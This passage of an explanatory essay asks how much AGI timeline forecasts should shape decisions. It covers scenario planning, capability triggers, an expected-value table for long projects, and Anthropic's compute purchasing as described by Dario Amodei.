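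Ignorance doesn't support an early date either. Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance, but this rule doesn't work for dates. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and the same chance by 2040 would rule out its arrival in the decade between. To spread the probability over the years, a forecaster needs evidence such as a base rate or a trend.

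### Would a better date change anything?

Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that better forecasts would be less useful than people supposed. Surveys and reports had already made AGI this century a respectable possibility, which he thought was much of the benefit of forecasting. On any reasonable forecast, he argued, companies needed to assess risks better and governments needed to start serious regulation, both as quickly as possible. He thought the right actions would differ greatly only between extremes, such as AGI in one year and AGI in a hundred.

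Brundage and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but the forecast didn't help them prepare much, because they still had to study each system's risks once it existed and get the attention of people who had ignored the forecasts.

Brundage's argument is weaker for expensive projects. If a safeguard would be useful only if AGI arrived within ten years, doubling the chance of that roughly doubles how much it is worth spending on the safeguard. Brundage accepted that such spending could be an exception. The extremes have also become more relevant since 2022, now that some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and others expect AGI around 2050.

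In a review drafted mostly by language models under human direction, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems would be valuable whether it arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it is coming soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is further off. Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier forecasts as a highly robust signal and predictions of specific years as highly fragile.

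### Scenarios and triggers

Planners can also prepare for an event without predicting when it will happen. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way. A detailed scenario helps people notice what they would need to have ready. Lifland told AXRP that his group wrote *AI 2027* because they thought no good scenario tried to follow events all the way through. But a planner with a limited budget still needs rough odds to decide how much to spend on each scenario.

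Another option is to decide in advance how to respond when AI reaches a certain level. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume long timelines should reconsider once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first threshold may be close. In September 2026, the best models could reportedly complete tasks about a working week long. If that length doubles every four months, they would reach two weeks around January 2027. As for the second threshold, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August.

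Sarma and colleagues warn against making such responses automatic. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic policy change. People can also dispute whether AI has reached a threshold, as they have with Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress.

A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a government wants to reform unemployment insurance before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours), and the reform will take three years. If time horizons double every four months, they will double nine times during the reform, so the government has to start when the horizon is 2,000 ÷ 2⁹, or about 4 hours. Models had passed that level by February 2026. If horizons double every seven months, the government can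 wait until the horizon reaches about 57 hours, which the best models had probably not reached by September.

So planners who use triggers still have to forecast how long AI will take to get from the first level to the second, though they don't need to say when it will reach the first.

### A five-year project

The date often matters less to a decision than people expect. Suppose a five-year project would do ten times as much good as a quick one if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, and no good otherwise. If there is a 50% chance that the AI arrives first, the longer project would still do five times as much good in expectation. It is the better choice as long as that chance is below 90%.

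The table shows the expected value of the longer project when the quick one is worth 1.

| Value of the longer project if it finishes in time | 20% chance that AI arrives first | 50% chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.75 |

The 20% column matches Ord's distribution, and the 50% column is close to Kokotajlo's in March 2026. Although their medians were eight years apart, Ord and Kokotajlo would therefore choose the same project in the first row, but they would choose different projects in the last.

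Ord applied this reasoning to his own work. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's future, he thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that concern too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and with a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, it keeps 80% of its expected value.

The calculation leaves out some advantages of quick work. Fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so each person's contribution may matter more. Some people who accept Ord's broad distribution also argue that an early arrival would be more dangerous, which makes preparing for it more valuable. If such considerations made the quick project four times as valuable, the ten-times project would have only 1.25 times its expected value, given a 50% chance of early arrival. Ord guesses that when someone's best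 option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

### When being a year out means bankruptcy

The date matters far more to a company buying computing power. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that building and reserving data centres takes a year or two, so Anthropic has to decide that far ahead how much it will need. The company's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach an annual rate of $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory commit to spending $1 trillion a year on computing from then on.

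If revenue grew only fivefold in the second year, from $100 billion to $500 billion, it would cover half of the $1 trillion bill. If growth ran a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. Amodei said that even $800 billion would leave the company bankrupt. It would also go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for a "country of geniuses" in mid-2027 but they arrived in mid-2028.

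A company that buys too much computing power because it got the date wrong goes out of business, while a writer who gets the date wrong may only waste the work put into a book. If the company buys too little, it can't serve all its customers, and a rival with more computing power may overtake it. The company therefore needs accurate probabilities for particular years, which forecasters are least able to provide.

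Amodei dealt with this by buying enough computing to do well if growth was strong, but not enough for another tenfold rise. Fortune (2026) reports that he accepted the risk of falling short instead. Patel objected that someone who expected a "country of geniuses" within one to three years should be buying far more. Amodei replied that the industry was on course to buy that much, with perhaps 300 gigawatts of computing in 2029 at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, or $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in total. Anthropic had told the White House to expect powerful AI by early 2027, but it didn't risk the company's survival on that date.
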